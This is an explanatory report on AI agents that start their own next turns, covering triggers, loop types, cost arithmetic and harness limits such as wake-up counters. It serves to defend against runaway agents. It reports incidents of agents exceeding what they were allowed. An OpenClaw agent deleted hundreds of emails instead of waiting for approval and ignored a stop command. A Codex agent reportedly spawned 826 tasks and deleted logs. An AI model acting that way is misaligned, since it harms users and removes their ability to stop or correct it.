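# Limits on AI agents that start their own next turn

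## How an agent starts its own next turn

An AI agent is a language model that uses ordinary software to work on a task. It reads files, runs commands or searches the web, and uses the results to choose its next step. In the simplest setup, the agent starts when a person sends a message and stops when it has answered. Many agents in use in 2026 can also start without a message, when a timer fires, a long job finishes or a goal remains unmet. Each of these starts can lead to another, so the people who build and run agents limit how often this can happen, for how long, and with how many agents at once.

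### Turns and the two loops

The model only takes in text and produces text. When a task needs an action, the model emits a tool call, a structured request such as "run this command and report the output". The harness is an ordinary program that calls the model, runs the tools and controls when another turn begins. A turn is the stretch of agent work from an input until the agent stops and yields.

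*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes what happens inside a turn of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model a prompt, and the model either requests a tool call or writes a message for the user. If it requests a tool call, the harness runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats, possibly hundreds of times, until the model writes a message and requests no more tools. That message ends the turn and returns control to the user.

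An agent's inner loop is the cycle of model and tool calls within a turn, and its outer loop is the cycle in which one turn leads to another. As long as a person reads every answer and types every new message, the outer loop can't continue without that person. A self-started turn begins without a new message from a person, so the outer loop can continue without one.

A hypothetical example shows why someone would want an agent to start its own next turn. A developer opens a pull request (a proposed code change) and tells an agent to watch it until its automated tests pass, fixing whatever fails. The tests run on a separate server and take twelve minutes. The agent has nothing to do during that time, and any fix it pushes afterward starts the tests over.

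The agent could stay in its turn and keep checking. *Autonomous agents that sleep*, a blog post about the same situation, identifies three problems with this: repeated checks cost money, the agent can't receive new instructions from the developer, and a crash erases any progress held only in memory. Pausing between checks fixes only the cost. The post recommends ending the turn as soon as the agent has pushed its change. A small program outside the agent then tracks the pull request and starts a new turn in the same saved conversation when the result arrives. The agent makes no model calls while it waits, but software now controls when it works.

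### What can start a turn

A trigger is whatever starts a turn. Grida's *Triggers*, a specification for agent sessions, reserves the word for origins other than a person, on the ground that these cross a trust boundary because the call to start work now comes from something other than the user. The model may have little evidence of that boundary, since a trigger reaches it as more text in the conversation, sometimes in the same role as a person's messages. The wording that the harness supplies therefore matters a good deal.

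The simplest trigger is a timer. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* (2026) gives an example for its coding agent, Claude Code: `/loop 5m check my PR, address review comments, and fix failing CI`. ("CI", continuous integration, here means the server that runs the tests.) The harness submits the same instruction every five minutes. If the tests take twelve minutes, the agent finds nothing to act on at five and ten minutes, and finds a result at fifteen.

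A wake-up is a trigger that returns an agent to the same session later, and a heartbeat is a wake-up that repeats at a set interval with a standing instruction. Hermes, an agent from Nous Research, has a heartbeat command. According to Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)*, the harness inserts the instruction between turns as a plain user message, and the inserted text tells the agent to reply briefly and stop if nothing meaningful has changed. The assistant agent OpenClaw sends a heartbeat every 30 minutes by default. Its standard prompt tells the model to read a checklist file, follow it, and reply with a fixed acknowledgement if nothing needs attention. The harness normally hides that acknowledgement from the user, but the heartbeat still costs as much as a full turn.

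An agent can also schedule its own next turn. If the developer leaves the interval out of the `/loop` command, Claude picks a delay between one minute and one hour after each round. It picks a short delay while a build is finishing and a longer one when nothing is pending. The harness prints the delay and the reason for it. Claude ends the loop by calling the scheduling tool with a stop instruction. If Claude neither reschedules nor stops, the harness schedules one fallback turn about twenty minutes later, and ends the loop if Claude again does neither.

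At the scheduled time, the agent receives the loop's prompt again. If the developer didn't supply one, Claude receives Anthropic's built-in prompt, which instructs it to continue unfinished work, then tend the current pull request, and, when nothing else is pending, run cleanup passes such as bug hunts. The prompt rules out new initiatives beyond that list, but an agent can nearly always find a reason to hunt for bugs.

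A background job can start the agent's next turn when it finishes, without a timer. The agent starts a command that keeps running after the turn ends, and when the command finishes, Claude Code delivers the result to the model as a new turn. For the pull request, the command could be a short script that waits for the test server and exits when the tests finish. The model then runs once per result and doesn't spend turns checking tests that are still running. In OpenClaw, a background task can post a system event to the main session and trigger the heartbeat early.

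An unfinished goal starts the next turn as soon as the last one ends. OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex* contrasts an ordinary prompt (ask, work, result, wait) with a goal (work, check, continue or complete). The tools differ in who does the checking and in what the agent hears afterwards:

- In Claude Code, the harness sends the condition and the conversation so far to a smaller, faster model. That model returns "met", "not yet met" or "impossible", with a short reason. After "not yet met", Claude takes the reason as guidance for its next turn.
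- In Hermes, as Nous Research's *Persistent Goals (/goal)* explains, a judge model reads the goal and the end of the agent's last reply. If the judge's verdict is "continue", the harness adds a continuation prompt as a plain user message. The judge is the same model as the worker unless the user configures another.
- In Codex, the harness inserts a continuation prompt that restates the objective and demands an audit against files, test output and other evidence. The working model can then mark the goal complete itself.

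Another agent can also trigger a turn. Anthropic's *Message your other Claude Code sessions* describes how one session can message another. If the receiving session is idle, the harness starts a new turn with the message. The receiving model gets the text, the sender's name and usually a reply address, but none of the sender's history or files. The harness also tells it that the message came from another session, not the user, and the message can't approve a pending permission request. The reply address makes a feedback path possible, in which the result of one step causes another step of the same kind. For example, a question from session A starts a turn in session B, B's answer starts a turn in A, and A may well send a follow-up.

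Finally, an outside event can start a turn. The test server can report a failure without the agent checking for it. In Claude Code, the report goes through a channel, a small server program that pushes it into the session. Claude Code wraps the text in a tag naming the channel, so that the model can tell it from typed input. If several reports arrive while the agent is busy, the model receives them together on the next turn and handles them as a group.

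### Sorting loops by what starts and stops them

The Claude Code team defines a loop as an agent repeating cycles of work until a stop condition is met. Anthropic distinguishes four types.

| Loop | What starts it | What stops it |
|---|---|---|
| Turn-based | A person's prompt | Claude judges the task complete, or needs more context |
| Goal-based | A person's prompt | The goal is met, or the turns run out |
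| Time-based | A set interval | A person cancels it, or the work completes |
| Proactive | An event or a schedule, with no person present | Each task ends when its goal is met; the routine runs until a person turns it off |

Anthropic also names what the person hands over in each case: the check, the stop condition, the trigger and, in a proactive loop, the prompt itself. This classification helps developers choose a loop, but it is less useful for deciding where limits belong because it classifies a whole loop by what first starts it. In a goal-based loop, a person starts only the first turn. If the pull request needs nine turns, the agent starts the other eight, and a developer who reads "a person's prompt" in the table could easily conclude that someone was supervising all nine.

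### Waking up later and delegating now

An agent can also extend its work by starting sub-agents, which are other agents that do part of that work. In Claude Code, each sub-agent has its own context window (the span of text that a model can take in at once) and returns a result to the agent that started it, as Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes.

Grida distinguishes a wake-up, which returns the agent to the same task later, from a child task, which does more work now. An agent that only needs to wait for the test server should book a wake-up rather than keep a sub-agent running just to track the time. If the tests come back with three unrelated failures, it makes more sense to start a sub-agent for each.

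Wake-ups and sub-agents grow differently, and a limit on one does not restrict the other. Wake-ups add turns to one session, one after another. Sub-agents add agents that run in parallel, and each can start more if the harness allows it. The two can also combine, since a turn that began with a wake-up may start sub-agents, and a sub-agent that finishes in the background gives its parent a new turn.

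### Why the outer loop has no natural end

The inner loop stops by default when the model writes a message without requesting a tool, which ends the turn. But a recurring timer keeps firing until someone cancels it, and an active goal keeps producing turns until something declares it met or hopeless. If no person is there, a model usually decides whether to stop.

That model may be wrong. Suppose the tests on the pull request fail because the test server has an expired password that the agent can't renew. The agent misreads the log as showing a temporary network fault and runs the tests again. Twelve minutes later it sees the same failure, misreads it the same way and tries again. No single turn looks absurd, but the agent bases its decision to start each new turn on the same misreading that led to the last one.

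Using a second model as judge helps somewhat, since it didn't produce the reasoning it is judging. But Anthropic's evaluator doesn't run commands or open files. It judges from what the agent has brought into the conversation, so if the agent has written "network fault, retrying", the evaluator correctly returns "not yet met" and the agent takes another turn. Nous Research warns that its judge sometimes declares a goal done when work remains and sometimes continues when the work is finished. If the judge model fails to answer, Hermes counts that as "continue". Nous Research accepts this because a fixed budget limits the number of turns, and calls that budget "the real backstop".

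Hermes lets the user add a mechanical check by requiring that a shell command, such as the test suite, succeed before the judge is consulted. This shows whether the tests pass, but not whether they can pass. With the expired password, a strict check would return "no" indefinitely, which is why Hermes also caps the retries. Claude Code's evaluator can return "impossible", but this is also a model's judgement. Even a written limit can depend on such a judgement. If a developer adds "or stop after 20 turns" to a Claude Code goal, Claude reports its progress against that clause and the evaluator reads the report.

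Most loops probably end as intended, when the tests pass or the pull request merges. For the rest, a dependable limit has to sit in the harness and hold whatever the model concludes. Such limits are of four kinds:

- **Count:** a wake-up counter blocks the next self-started turn after a set number in a row, until a person acts.
- **Idleness:** an idle-only trigger fires only when no turn is running and no input from a person is waiting.
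- **Time:** the harness spaces wake-ups out and makes them expire, as Claude Code does with recurring tasks after seven days.
- **Descent:** the harness restricts how many generations of sub-agents may exist below the first agent, and how many agents may be open at once.

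## What runaway agents cost and how to estimate the exposure

These limits need to be tighter for agents that can spend more or do more damage before a limit stops them. A few published cases show how much runaway agents have spent or damaged, and some arithmetic gives an estimate for a particular agent.

### An accounting agent's $50,000 loop

Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026) recounts a case study from *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Mandiant, Google Cloud's security firm. An accounting agent got into a loop, with no attacker involved, and made more than 15,000 expensive API calls (requests to other software, here billed per use) in under an hour. It ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges and disrupted live business transactions.

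*One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026), a company blog post about the same case, describes the cause. The agent was reconciling a financial company's ledger when it hit a corrupted null value. The tool it called to format the record failed, and the agent kept trying to force a correction.

This was probably an inner loop. Churchill calls it a "recursive reasoning loop", and neither account mentions a timer, a finished job or anything else that would start a new turn. If it was an inner loop, a wake-up counter would not have helped, because the agent spent the whole $50,000 in one turn. Stopping it would have required a cap on calls or spending within the turn. "Recursive" might also mean that the agent kept starting copies of itself. The pace fits that reading too, because 15,000 calls in an hour is more than four a second, which is fast for one model waiting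 for each result before its next step. In that case, a depth limit could have helped.

### How common runaways are

Cognizant (2026), a consultancy, surveyed 250 people who manage technology spending at companies in the US, the UK and India between August 27 and September 5, 2026. All were directors or above, at companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue. It reported that:

- 97% of the organizations had had an agent session escalate beyond expected cost or activity.
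- 36% had had runaway sessions with a material effect on budget or operations.
- 32% had loop and retry breakers, which automatically stop an agent that keeps repeating itself. This was the least used safeguard on the survey's list.

The 97% figure is hard to interpret because Cognizant's article paraphrases the questions without printing them, and "beyond expected" could cover a session that cost two dollars when someone expected one. The 36% figure is more informative, though each respondent presumably decided what counted as material. Cognizant also has an interest in the answer, since the article promotes its product for controlling AI costs. The article doesn't compare companies with and without loop breakers, the comparison that would help most in deciding whether to build one.

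### High spending without a runaway

A very large bill can be deliberate. Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw creator burned through $1.3 million in OpenAI API tokens* describes a month in which Peter Steinberger's team of three ran about 100 Codex agents on the OpenClaw project. The agents reviewed pull requests, looked for security flaws and wrote fixes. They made 7.6 million requests and used 603 billion tokens (word fragments), at a cost of $1,305,088.81. OpenAI, which employs Steinberger, paid the bill. Steinberger said that turning off a faster, more expensive mode would have cut it to about $300,000. He regarded the month as an experiment in how people would build software if token prices didn't matter.

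That works out to about $1,800 an hour for the whole fleet, while the accounting agent spent at more than 25 times that rate. But the accounting agent was a runaway because nobody had chosen the spending and the work was making no progress, not because of the rate. An agent that wastes $40 a week rechecking a merged pull request is also a runaway, and probably a much more common kind.

A sudden bill may also come from stolen keys rather than a loop. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) reports that a thief with stolen keys made more than 500,000 model calls in under eight hours, costing the victim nearly a million dollars. When spending spikes, it therefore makes sense to check which key made the calls, and from where, before looking for a faulty agent.

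### Estimating the cost of repeated wake-ups

The simplest estimate multiplies the number of turns by the cost of a turn. An agent that wakes every 5 minutes takes 2,016 turns over the seven days that Claude Code allows a recurring task to run. At an assumed $0.30 per turn, that costs $604.80. OpenClaw's default heartbeat, every 30 minutes, comes to 336 turns and $100.80 a week at the same price. Left on for a year, it costs more than $5,200, even if the agent never finds anything to do.

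The $0.30 per turn should come from measurement. A developer can run the agent for a few dozen turns and average the cost, but should also note the most expensive turn, because a stuck agent tends to produce turns like it. The measured cost depends on whether the turns come from early or late in a session.

### Why later turns cost more

A model doesn't remember earlier calls, so the harness sends it the whole conversation again each time. Suppose a session starts with c tokens of instructions and tool descriptions, and each turn adds g tokens. If each turn makes one model call, turn k reads c + kg tokens, and n turns together read:

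nc + gn(n + 1)/2

With c = 20,000, g = 2,000 and n = 100, the total is 2 million plus 10.1 million, or 12.1 million tokens. The conversation is only 220,000 tokens long by the end, so nearly all of the bill is for rereading. At an assumed $3 per million tokens, the hundred turns cost $36.30, rising from about $0.07 for the first turn to $0.66 for the last.

The second term grows with the square of n, so doubling the session from 100 to 200 turns raises the total to 44.2 million tokens, more than three and a half times as many. This is a good reason to limit session length as well as wake-up rate.

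Most agents make several model calls in a turn, and the model rereads the conversation on each call. For these agents, n should be the number of calls, and g should be the number of tokens each call adds. If the agent makes five calls in each of the hundred turns, and each call adds 400 tokens, the final conversation is the same length, but the model reads 60.1 million tokens in total.

The formula leaves out the higher price that providers usually charge for text the model writes. This matters little in this example, because even if the model had written all 200,000 added tokens, at an assumed $15 per million, they would add only $3.

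### Caching and compression

Two common techniques lower the bill. With prompt caching, the provider stores its processing of the beginning of a prompt and charges less when a later prompt begins the same way. With context compression, the harness replaces older parts of the conversation with a summary.

The table applies each technique to the hundred-turn session. It assumes cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price and compression after turn 50 shrinks the conversation back to its starting size. It leaves out the cost of writing the summary and any surcharge for storing text in the cache.

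| Version of the 100-turn session | Tokens read | Cost at $3 per million |
|---|---|---|
| One call per turn | 12.1 million | $36.30 |
| One call per turn, with caching | 12.1 million, of which 11.88 million cached | $4.22 |
| One call per turn, with compression | 7.1 million | $21.30 |
| Five calls per turn | 60.1 million | $180.30 |

Caching makes rereading cheaper, but the total number of tokens reread still grows with the square of the number of turns. The savings also depend on timing, because providers keep cached text only for a limited period, often minutes. Suppose the conversation is 200,000 tokens long and the cache lasts five minutes after each use. If the agent wakes every 4 minutes, rereading the conversation costs about $0.06 each time, or $0.90 an hour. If it wakes every 12 minutes, the cache has expired and rereading costs $0.60 each time, or $3 an hour. A longer interval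 doesn't always save money, so it helps to work out the cost at both intervals before choosing one.

If the harness compresses the context every 50 turns, the average turn reads 71,000 tokens however long the session lasts. The 2,016 turns of the five-minute loop would then read about 143 million tokens and cost roughly $430, in the same range as the flat estimate of $604.80. Without compression, the formula gives 4.1 billion tokens and more than $12,000. The last turn would have to read about four million tokens, so most sessions would hit the model's context limit long before the week ended.

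Compression adds its own cost because the summary replaces cached text, and the provider charges full price for the new part on the next call. The summary can also omit that the agent has already tried a certain fix three times, in which case the agent may well try it again.

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security, gives a steeper example of rising costs in its 2026 list of risks for applications built on language models. As SC Media quotes it, the cost per turn climbs from roughly $0.001 on the first turn to about $0.50 by turn 100. At $3 per million tokens, that is about 330 tokens on the first turn and 167,000 on the last. A coding agent starts with far more instructions than that, so its first turn costs more and its cost per turn rises by a smaller factor. If the cost rises in even steps, OWASP's hundred turns total about $25. OWASP notes that each request stays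 within its own budget, so no rate limit triggers, but many sessions together can cost hundreds of dollars. To catch this, a developer has to set an alarm on the total for a session or an account.

### Costs that a token estimate misses

Agents can also spend money on things other than model calls. *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network* (Cross, 2026) describes an agent that rented five large cloud servers from Amazon for a job that a server costing $5 to $10 a month could have handled. Amazon billed its operator $6,531.30 for 24 hours and later reduced the bill to $1,894. For an agent that can rent servers, the estimate should also include the number of servers times the hourly price times the hours until someone shuts them down, since the servers may keep running after the agent stops.

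Sub-agents multiply every figure given so far. For example, Cross (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agent Spends $78,000 Unsupervised, Deletes Logs* that a single prompt to a Codex agent led to 826 child tasks and an estimated cost of $78,000.

If no limit in the harness applies, the loss is the rate of spending multiplied by how long someone takes to notice and stop the agent. InfoQ (2026) reports that Amazon's activity log records a model call or a new server within minutes, while the cost shows up in billing data a day later. Automatic budget actions also wait for the budget data to refresh, so a burst of spending can run for hours before they take effect. At the accounting agent's rate, ten minutes of delay costs about $8,000 and a full day would cost $1.2 million. An alarm on the number of calls or new servers therefore limits the loss much better than an alarm on spending.

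Churchill goes further and argues for a check before each billable action. If the next call would cross a limit, the check halts the agent and alerts a person. This seems right for any agent that can spend quickly, because even an immediate alarm needs someone awake to answer it. It also makes the worst case easy to state, since the most the agent can spend is the limit plus the cost of any calls already under way.

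### Harm that doesn't appear on the bill

A cheap loop can still do a lot of damage. Churchill notes that the accounting agent had direct write access to billing databases, so a failed correction could disrupt real transactions. If the agent had only been allowed to propose corrections, it would have wasted money without changing the ledger.

Il Foglio's *How AI agents end up running amok (humans are to blame)* (2026) describes a case in which the cost of the model calls hardly mattered. Summer Yue, who heads alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked an OpenClaw agent to suggest changes to her inbox and wait for approval. Instead, it deleted hundreds of emails. Yue told it to stop from her phone, but that had no effect, and she had to run to her computer to shut the process down. A spending cap would probably not have prevented the loss, because deleting an email costs almost nothing.

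So it makes sense to count outside actions separately from money. In the hypothetical pull request with the expired password, the agent reruns the tests every twelve minutes. If the developer leaves at 6 p.m. and comes back at 9 a.m., the agent can fit in 75 rounds. Several things can add up over that night:

- **Repeated outside actions.** If the agent posts a comment each time it retries, everyone who follows the pull request gets 75 notifications. An agent that emails customers or places orders can do something worse 75 times, and nobody can unsend an email.
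- **Used-up quotas.** The tests occupy the test server for 15 hours, which may exhaust the team's monthly allowance or hold up other people's work. The same can happen with model access. On a flat subscription, the loop may add nothing to the bill and still leave the developer unable to use the agent the next morning.
- **Changes nobody reviewed.** If the agent tries a slightly different fix in each round, the developer finds up to 75 changes to the code. At five minutes each, reviewing them takes more than six hours. A developer without six hours to spare may just look at the last one and merge it.

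## Capping consecutive self-started turns

A wake-up counter tracks how many turns an agent has started on its own since a person last acted, and blocks the next self-started turn when the count reaches a limit, N. It would have stopped the pull-request agent early in the evening.

### The algorithm

The harness keeps one count per session and applies these rules each time a trigger arrives:

```
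if a person sent the input:
    count = 0
    start a turn
else if count < N:
    count = count + 1
    start a turn
else:
    hold the trigger
    tell the person
```

These rules guarantee that at most N self-started turns follow each input from a person.

The cap has to hold through crashes and simultaneous triggers. The harness should add one to the count before each self-started turn runs. If it waits until afterward, a turn that crashes the harness goes uncounted, and the same trigger could start it again after the restart. It should also save the count to disk with the session, because a count held only in memory returns to zero at every restart. The harness also has to check the count against the cap and add one in a single operation. Otherwise, if two triggers arrive together, it could read the same count for both and start two turns when only one is allowed.

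The table shows the count after each event in two versions of the evening for the hypothetical pull request with the expired password, with N set to 5. In both, the developer asks the agent at 6 p.m. to get the tests passing, and each test run takes twelve minutes. The agent's own turns are short and are counted as taking no time.

| Time | Developer stays away | Developer writes at 6:40 |
|---|---|---|
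| 6:00 | Request from developer: 0 | Request from developer: 0 |
| 6:12 | Test result: 1 | Test result: 1 |
| 6:24 | Test result: 2 | Test result: 2 |
| 6:36 | Test result: 3 | Test result: 3 |
| 6:40 | | Message from developer: 0 |
| 6:48 | Test result: 4 | Test result: 1 |
| 7:00 | Test result: 5 | Test result: 2 |
| 7:12 | Test result held | Test result: 3 |
| 7:24 | | Test result: 4 |
| 7:36 | | Test result: 5 |
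| 7:48 | | Test result held |

If the developer stays away, the agent takes five self-started turns. The harness holds the result that arrives at 7:12, and the agent doesn't rerun the tests, so no more results arrive. At the $0.30 per turn assumed earlier, the five turns cost $1.50, compared with $22.50 for 75 rounds by 9 a.m.

In the other version, the developer writes at 6:40 only to ask for a typo fix. The count still returns to zero, and the agent takes eight self-started turns in total, although nobody has looked at the failing tests. Resetting the count after any message makes sense only if the person who writes is also paying attention, which is often but not always true. A stricter harness could reset the count only when the person explicitly approves more turns, but this would add a step to every ordinary conversation.

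### What may reset the counter

Only new input from a person should reset the counter. Most other things that reach the agent can be consequences of its own earlier turns:

- **Tool results.** These arrive throughout every turn, so a counter that they reset would hardly ever get past 1.
- **Finished jobs.** The agent started the test run, so the result follows from its own last turn.
- **The agent's own messages.** This includes reminders that it schedules for itself.
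- **Messages from other agents.** If A's question resets B's counter and B's answer resets A's, the two can exchange messages forever. If neither message resets anything and N is 5, each agent gets at most five self-started turns. Sub-agents need a further rule, since a new one would otherwise start with a count of zero.

Even text from a person sometimes shouldn't reset the counter. For example, hyperhive, an open-source harness for groups of Claude agents, redelivers a message if the container restarts before the turn ends. If a person's message leads to a turn that crashes the harness, and each redelivery resets the counter, the crash can repeat indefinitely. The harness should therefore let each message reset the counter only once.

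If the agent comments on a pull request from the developer's account, the code-hosting site may also report the comment as the developer's. It is safer to reset the count of self-started turns only for messages from the interface where the developer types to the agent, and to treat everything from the code-hosting site as an outside event.

### Why a counter can't rely on message roles

Most model interfaces label each message with a role, such as "user" or "assistant". A user-role message is not a reliable signal to reset the counter, because many harnesses also use that role for their own wake-ups. GitHub's *The agent loop* describes an example from Copilot CLI, GitHub's command-line coding agent. If the agent stops in autopilot mode without marking its task complete, the harness inserts a synthetic user message telling it to keep working. Hermes also sends its heartbeats and goal prompts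 as user messages.

A counter based on role resets to zero at each of these messages. The wake-up then raises it to 1 at most, so it never reaches N. This bug is easy to miss because the counter appears to work in a test where a person types every message.

Claude Code has a similar problem in its hooks, which are commands or other handlers that the harness runs at fixed points in a session. Despite its name, the `UserPromptSubmit` hook event is an unreliable place to reset a counter. According to Anthropic's *Hooks reference*, it also fires when a scheduled task starts, when a background sub-agent reports back and when another session sends a message. The documented input contains the text of the prompt but no field for who or what submitted it.

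This event is a better place to enforce the limit than to reset the count, because a hook there can block a prompt before it reaches the model. Claude Code normally includes the blocked text in the block message and saves that message in the session's transcript. By default, however, the prompt goes through if the hook fails or takes longer than 30 seconds. Recent versions let the developer block the prompt in those cases by setting `onFailure` to `"block"` for command and HTTP hooks.

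The reliable solution is for the harness to record each trigger's origin (person, timer, job, goal, agent or outside event) when it creates the trigger. Hyperhive's old self-continue feature did this by labelling its messages as coming from "self". Tessl's copy of the type definitions for Anthropic's agent toolkit shows an `isSynthetic` field on user messages, separate from their type, but the field is optional, so its absence is ambiguous. If a harness treats every unlabelled message as human, it will reset the counter by mistake as soon as a component omits the label. It is better to label the human messages and count all others as self-started.

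### Consecutive, lifetime and rolling-window counts

The wake-up counter is a consecutive count because it resets to zero when a person acts. A lifetime count never resets during a task or session. A rolling-window count includes only recent events.

Bernstein is a supervisor program that starts agents and restarts them when they fail. Its *Agent crash loops and the parked state* describes a rolling window that allows three restarts within 60 seconds, with the wait before each one growing by half a second, up to five seconds. If another failure follows within the window, Bernstein parks the session and does not start it again until an operator intervenes. An agent that stays up for a while regains its full allowance automatically.

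Bernstein counts crashes, not self-started turns, and a 60-second window suits crashes because they repeat quickly. The same limit would never stop the pull-request agent, which starts a turn every twelve minutes. Even a limit of five turns per hour would not stop it, because the first turn drops out of the window just as the sixth is due. The agent could continue at that pace all night.

| Count | What lowers it | What it catches | What it can miss |
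|---|---|---|---|
| Consecutive | Input from a person | Slow and fast loops while nobody is there | Loops that a person keeps restarting without noticing |
| Lifetime | A new task or session | All loops, eventually | Nothing within the task, but it also stops long useful work |
| Rolling-window | Time | Fast loops | Loops slower than the limit |

A harness can combine a consecutive limit with a lifetime limit. For the pull request, limits of 5 and 40 respectively would let the developer extend the work several times, but would still stop it if the developer kept typing "continue" without reading the results.

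### What happens at the limit

The simplest response when an agent reaches the cap is to stop it. The session stays as it was, but the person may not know that the agent stopped early, because a silent agent looks much like one that is waiting for tests.

When a run hits its cap, the harness could give the model one last call to write a summary, without tools so that the call can't extend the work. If the model misread the log during the run, its summary may repeat the mistake, so the harness should add facts of its own. *How the caps fit together*, from the documentation for Tilth, a harness for unattended coding, shows the report from a run that hit its limit of eight iterations on one task. The run had used 2% of its allowed time and 3.8% of its allowed tokens, with two tasks done, one failed and two pending. A person reading the report can immediately see which limit stopped the run.

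A harness can also ask the person whether to continue, which works well when someone is at the keyboard. In a script, nobody will answer, so the safe default is to stop.

Parking is the strictest response because it also stops later triggers from restarting the agent. When Bernstein parks an agent, it publishes a single event with the last error and the number of attempts, and only the command `bernstein agents resume` can bring the agent back. According to its documentation, persistent crashes almost always come from a real fault, such as an expired token, which more restarts won't fix. More restarts wouldn't fix the expired password on the test server either.

 

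For work that runs overnight, parking is usually better than asking, as long as only a person can run the command to resume. `tilth resume` retries the failed task with a fresh allowance of iterations, so the limit has no effect if a developer puts that command in a script that runs after every failure, or if the agent can run it itself.

### Limits in AutoGen, Claude Code, Copilot CLI and Pi

AutoGen, a Microsoft framework from 2023 for conversations between agents, had a parameter called `max_consecutive_auto_reply` that capped how many replies an agent could send in a row without human input. A human reply reset the count. At the cap, AutoGen either asked the person for input or ended the conversation, depending on the mode. Its 2025 redesign replaced the parameter with separate stopping conditions, such as a maximum number of messages.

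Claude Code limits its Stop hook, which runs when Claude finishes responding. The hook can block Claude from stopping and give it a reason to continue, such as tests that must pass first. Anthropic treats what follows as part of the same turn, but under this report's definition it is a self-started turn, because Claude had already finished responding.

An earlier version of Anthropic's documentation advised hook authors to prevent endless loops themselves by checking `stop_hook_active`, a field that is true when a Stop hook has already made Claude continue. A hook that lets Claude stop whenever the field is true can force only one continuation. Claude Code now also has a built-in limit. After Stop hooks have blocked Claude from stopping eight times in a row, the harness overrides the next block and ends the turn. Developers can raise the limit with `CLAUDE_CODE_STOP_HOOK_BLOCK_CAP`.

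However, this count returns to zero each time Claude calls a tool. The harness ends the turn if Claude answers eight times that it can't renew the password, but if Claude reruns the tests after each block, the count never gets past 1. So the built-in limit stops an agent that has given up, but not one that keeps trying something useless. To stop both, a developer has to keep a separate count or use the `stop_hook_active` check.

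In Copilot CLI, the option `--max-autopilot-continues` limits the continuation messages described above. GitHub recommends it especially for scripts, where nobody can intervene, and gives this example:

`copilot --autopilot --yolo --max-autopilot-continues 10 -p "YOUR PROMPT HERE"`

The `--yolo` option grants the agent every permission, so the limit matters a good deal here. The continuation message also tells the agent to try to resolve errors and make its own decisions about open questions. That is good advice when a test fails, but it pushes an agent with an expired password to keep going.

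Developers should set the limit on continuation messages in autopilot mode themselves, because the documented defaults conflict. An April 2026 version of GitHub's command reference gives the default as unlimited, while other documentation for the tool gives it as five. The reference also describes an `agentStop` hook that can force another turn. The limit may not apply to turns forced by the hook, so anyone who uses both should test whether it does.

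A goal extension for Pi, an open-source coding agent, counts self-started turns over the lifetime of each goal. Automatic continuation is off by default, and when a user turns it on, each goal gets three self-started turns. A message from the user doesn't reset the count. If a message arrives while a continuation is queued or running, the extension stops continuing that goal altogether.

To recognize such a message, the extension checks whether the input contains a sentence from its own continuation prompt. This check is fragile, but it fails fairly safely, because if another program sends a message, the extension treats it as coming from a person and stops. A more serious weakness is that the count is kept only in memory. The extension writes each continuation to the session's log but doesn't read the log back, so a restart allows three more turns.

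The meaning of zero also differs between tools. In Copilot CLI, a limit of 0 disables automatic continuation. In the Pi extension, 0 is invalid, so the default of three applies. In Tilth's optional limit on calls to its evaluator, 0 means no limit.

### Designs without a cap

CodeWhale, a terminal program for open-weight coding models, deliberately has no limit on continuations. According to codewhale-tui's *Goal loop orchestrator*, the source code that decides whether to continue, a goal should run "until done" and not for a fixed number of turns. The loop ends when the model reports that it is finished or blocked, when the user pauses or clears the goal, or when an optional budget of tokens or time runs out. One test checks that a goal without a budget still continues after a million continuations.

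A reasonable argument for this is that a token budget measures cost more directly than a count of turns, since a turn may cost a cent or several dollars. But both budgets are optional, and without them only the model or the user can end the loop. At $0.30 per turn, a million continuations would cost $300,000. A token budget also does little to limit outside actions.

CodeWhale's design therefore seems fine for a user who always sets a budget and whose agent only edits local files. For an agent that posts comments or sends email, a cap on consecutive self-started turns is still useful because it limits how many times in a row the agent can start itself and act.

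The hyperhive developers removed `request_next_turn`, which let an agent start another turn immediately, instead of capping its use. According to hyperhive's *Turn loop + MCP*, it is better for an agent to end its turn and wait for a message, a reminder or a finished job, because ending the turn saves the session and some wake-ups reach the harness only between turns. Runaway loops were not the reason for the removal.

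This change removes the fastest loop, but an agent can still start its own turns by scheduling a reminder, waking up and scheduling another. By default, hyperhive allows at most 50 pending reminders per agent, but an agent that schedules one at a time never reaches that limit. Stopping this slower loop would still require a wake-up counter.

### Choosing N

The best published evidence on such limits concerns steps inside a task (each step is one model call and the tool use that follows), not self-started turns. In *More with Less*, Gao and Peng (2025) ran a coding agent with three models from 2025 on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues from GitHub. They call each step a "turn".

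The study first ran the agent without a limit, recorded how many steps each task took, and then set limits from those records. With Claude 4 Sonnet, for example, a quarter of the tasks took 44 steps or fewer, half took 52 or fewer, and three quarters took about 64 or fewer. After each step, the harness showed the agent how many remained. In a third setup, the agent started with the median number of steps and, if it ran out, got one extension up to the 75th percentile.

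| Model | No limit | 25th percentile | 75th percentile | Median, with one extension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 75 solved, $585 | 60 solved, $313 | 71 solved, $447 | 70 solved, $387 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63 solved, $408 | 26 solved, $51 | 65 solved, $129 | 64 solved, $98 |
| GPT 4.1 | 62 solved, $322 | 49 solved, $120 | 57 solved, $198 | 59 solved, $174 |

A limit at the 75th percentile cut costs by 24% to 68%, with results ranging from five fewer solved tasks to two more. The extension saved another 12% to 24%. A limit at the 25th percentile did much more damage, especially with Gemini, which produced no fix on 63 tasks.

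Limiting the number of steps saves many input tokens because the agent rereads its earlier steps each time, so the last steps of a long run use the most. With Gemini, the 75th-percentile limit reduced the number of steps by 28% and the input tokens by 65%.

The differences in solved tasks are less certain. Gemini's improvement from 63 to 65 tasks out of 100 could easily be chance. Gao and Peng suggest that a limit keeps the agent focused. In one case, the limited agent fixed a bug in 35 steps, while the unlimited one misread an error message and produced a wrong fix after 82. Their explanation may be right, but the limited agents also received reminders of how many steps they had left, so the study can't separate the effect of the limit from that of the reminders.

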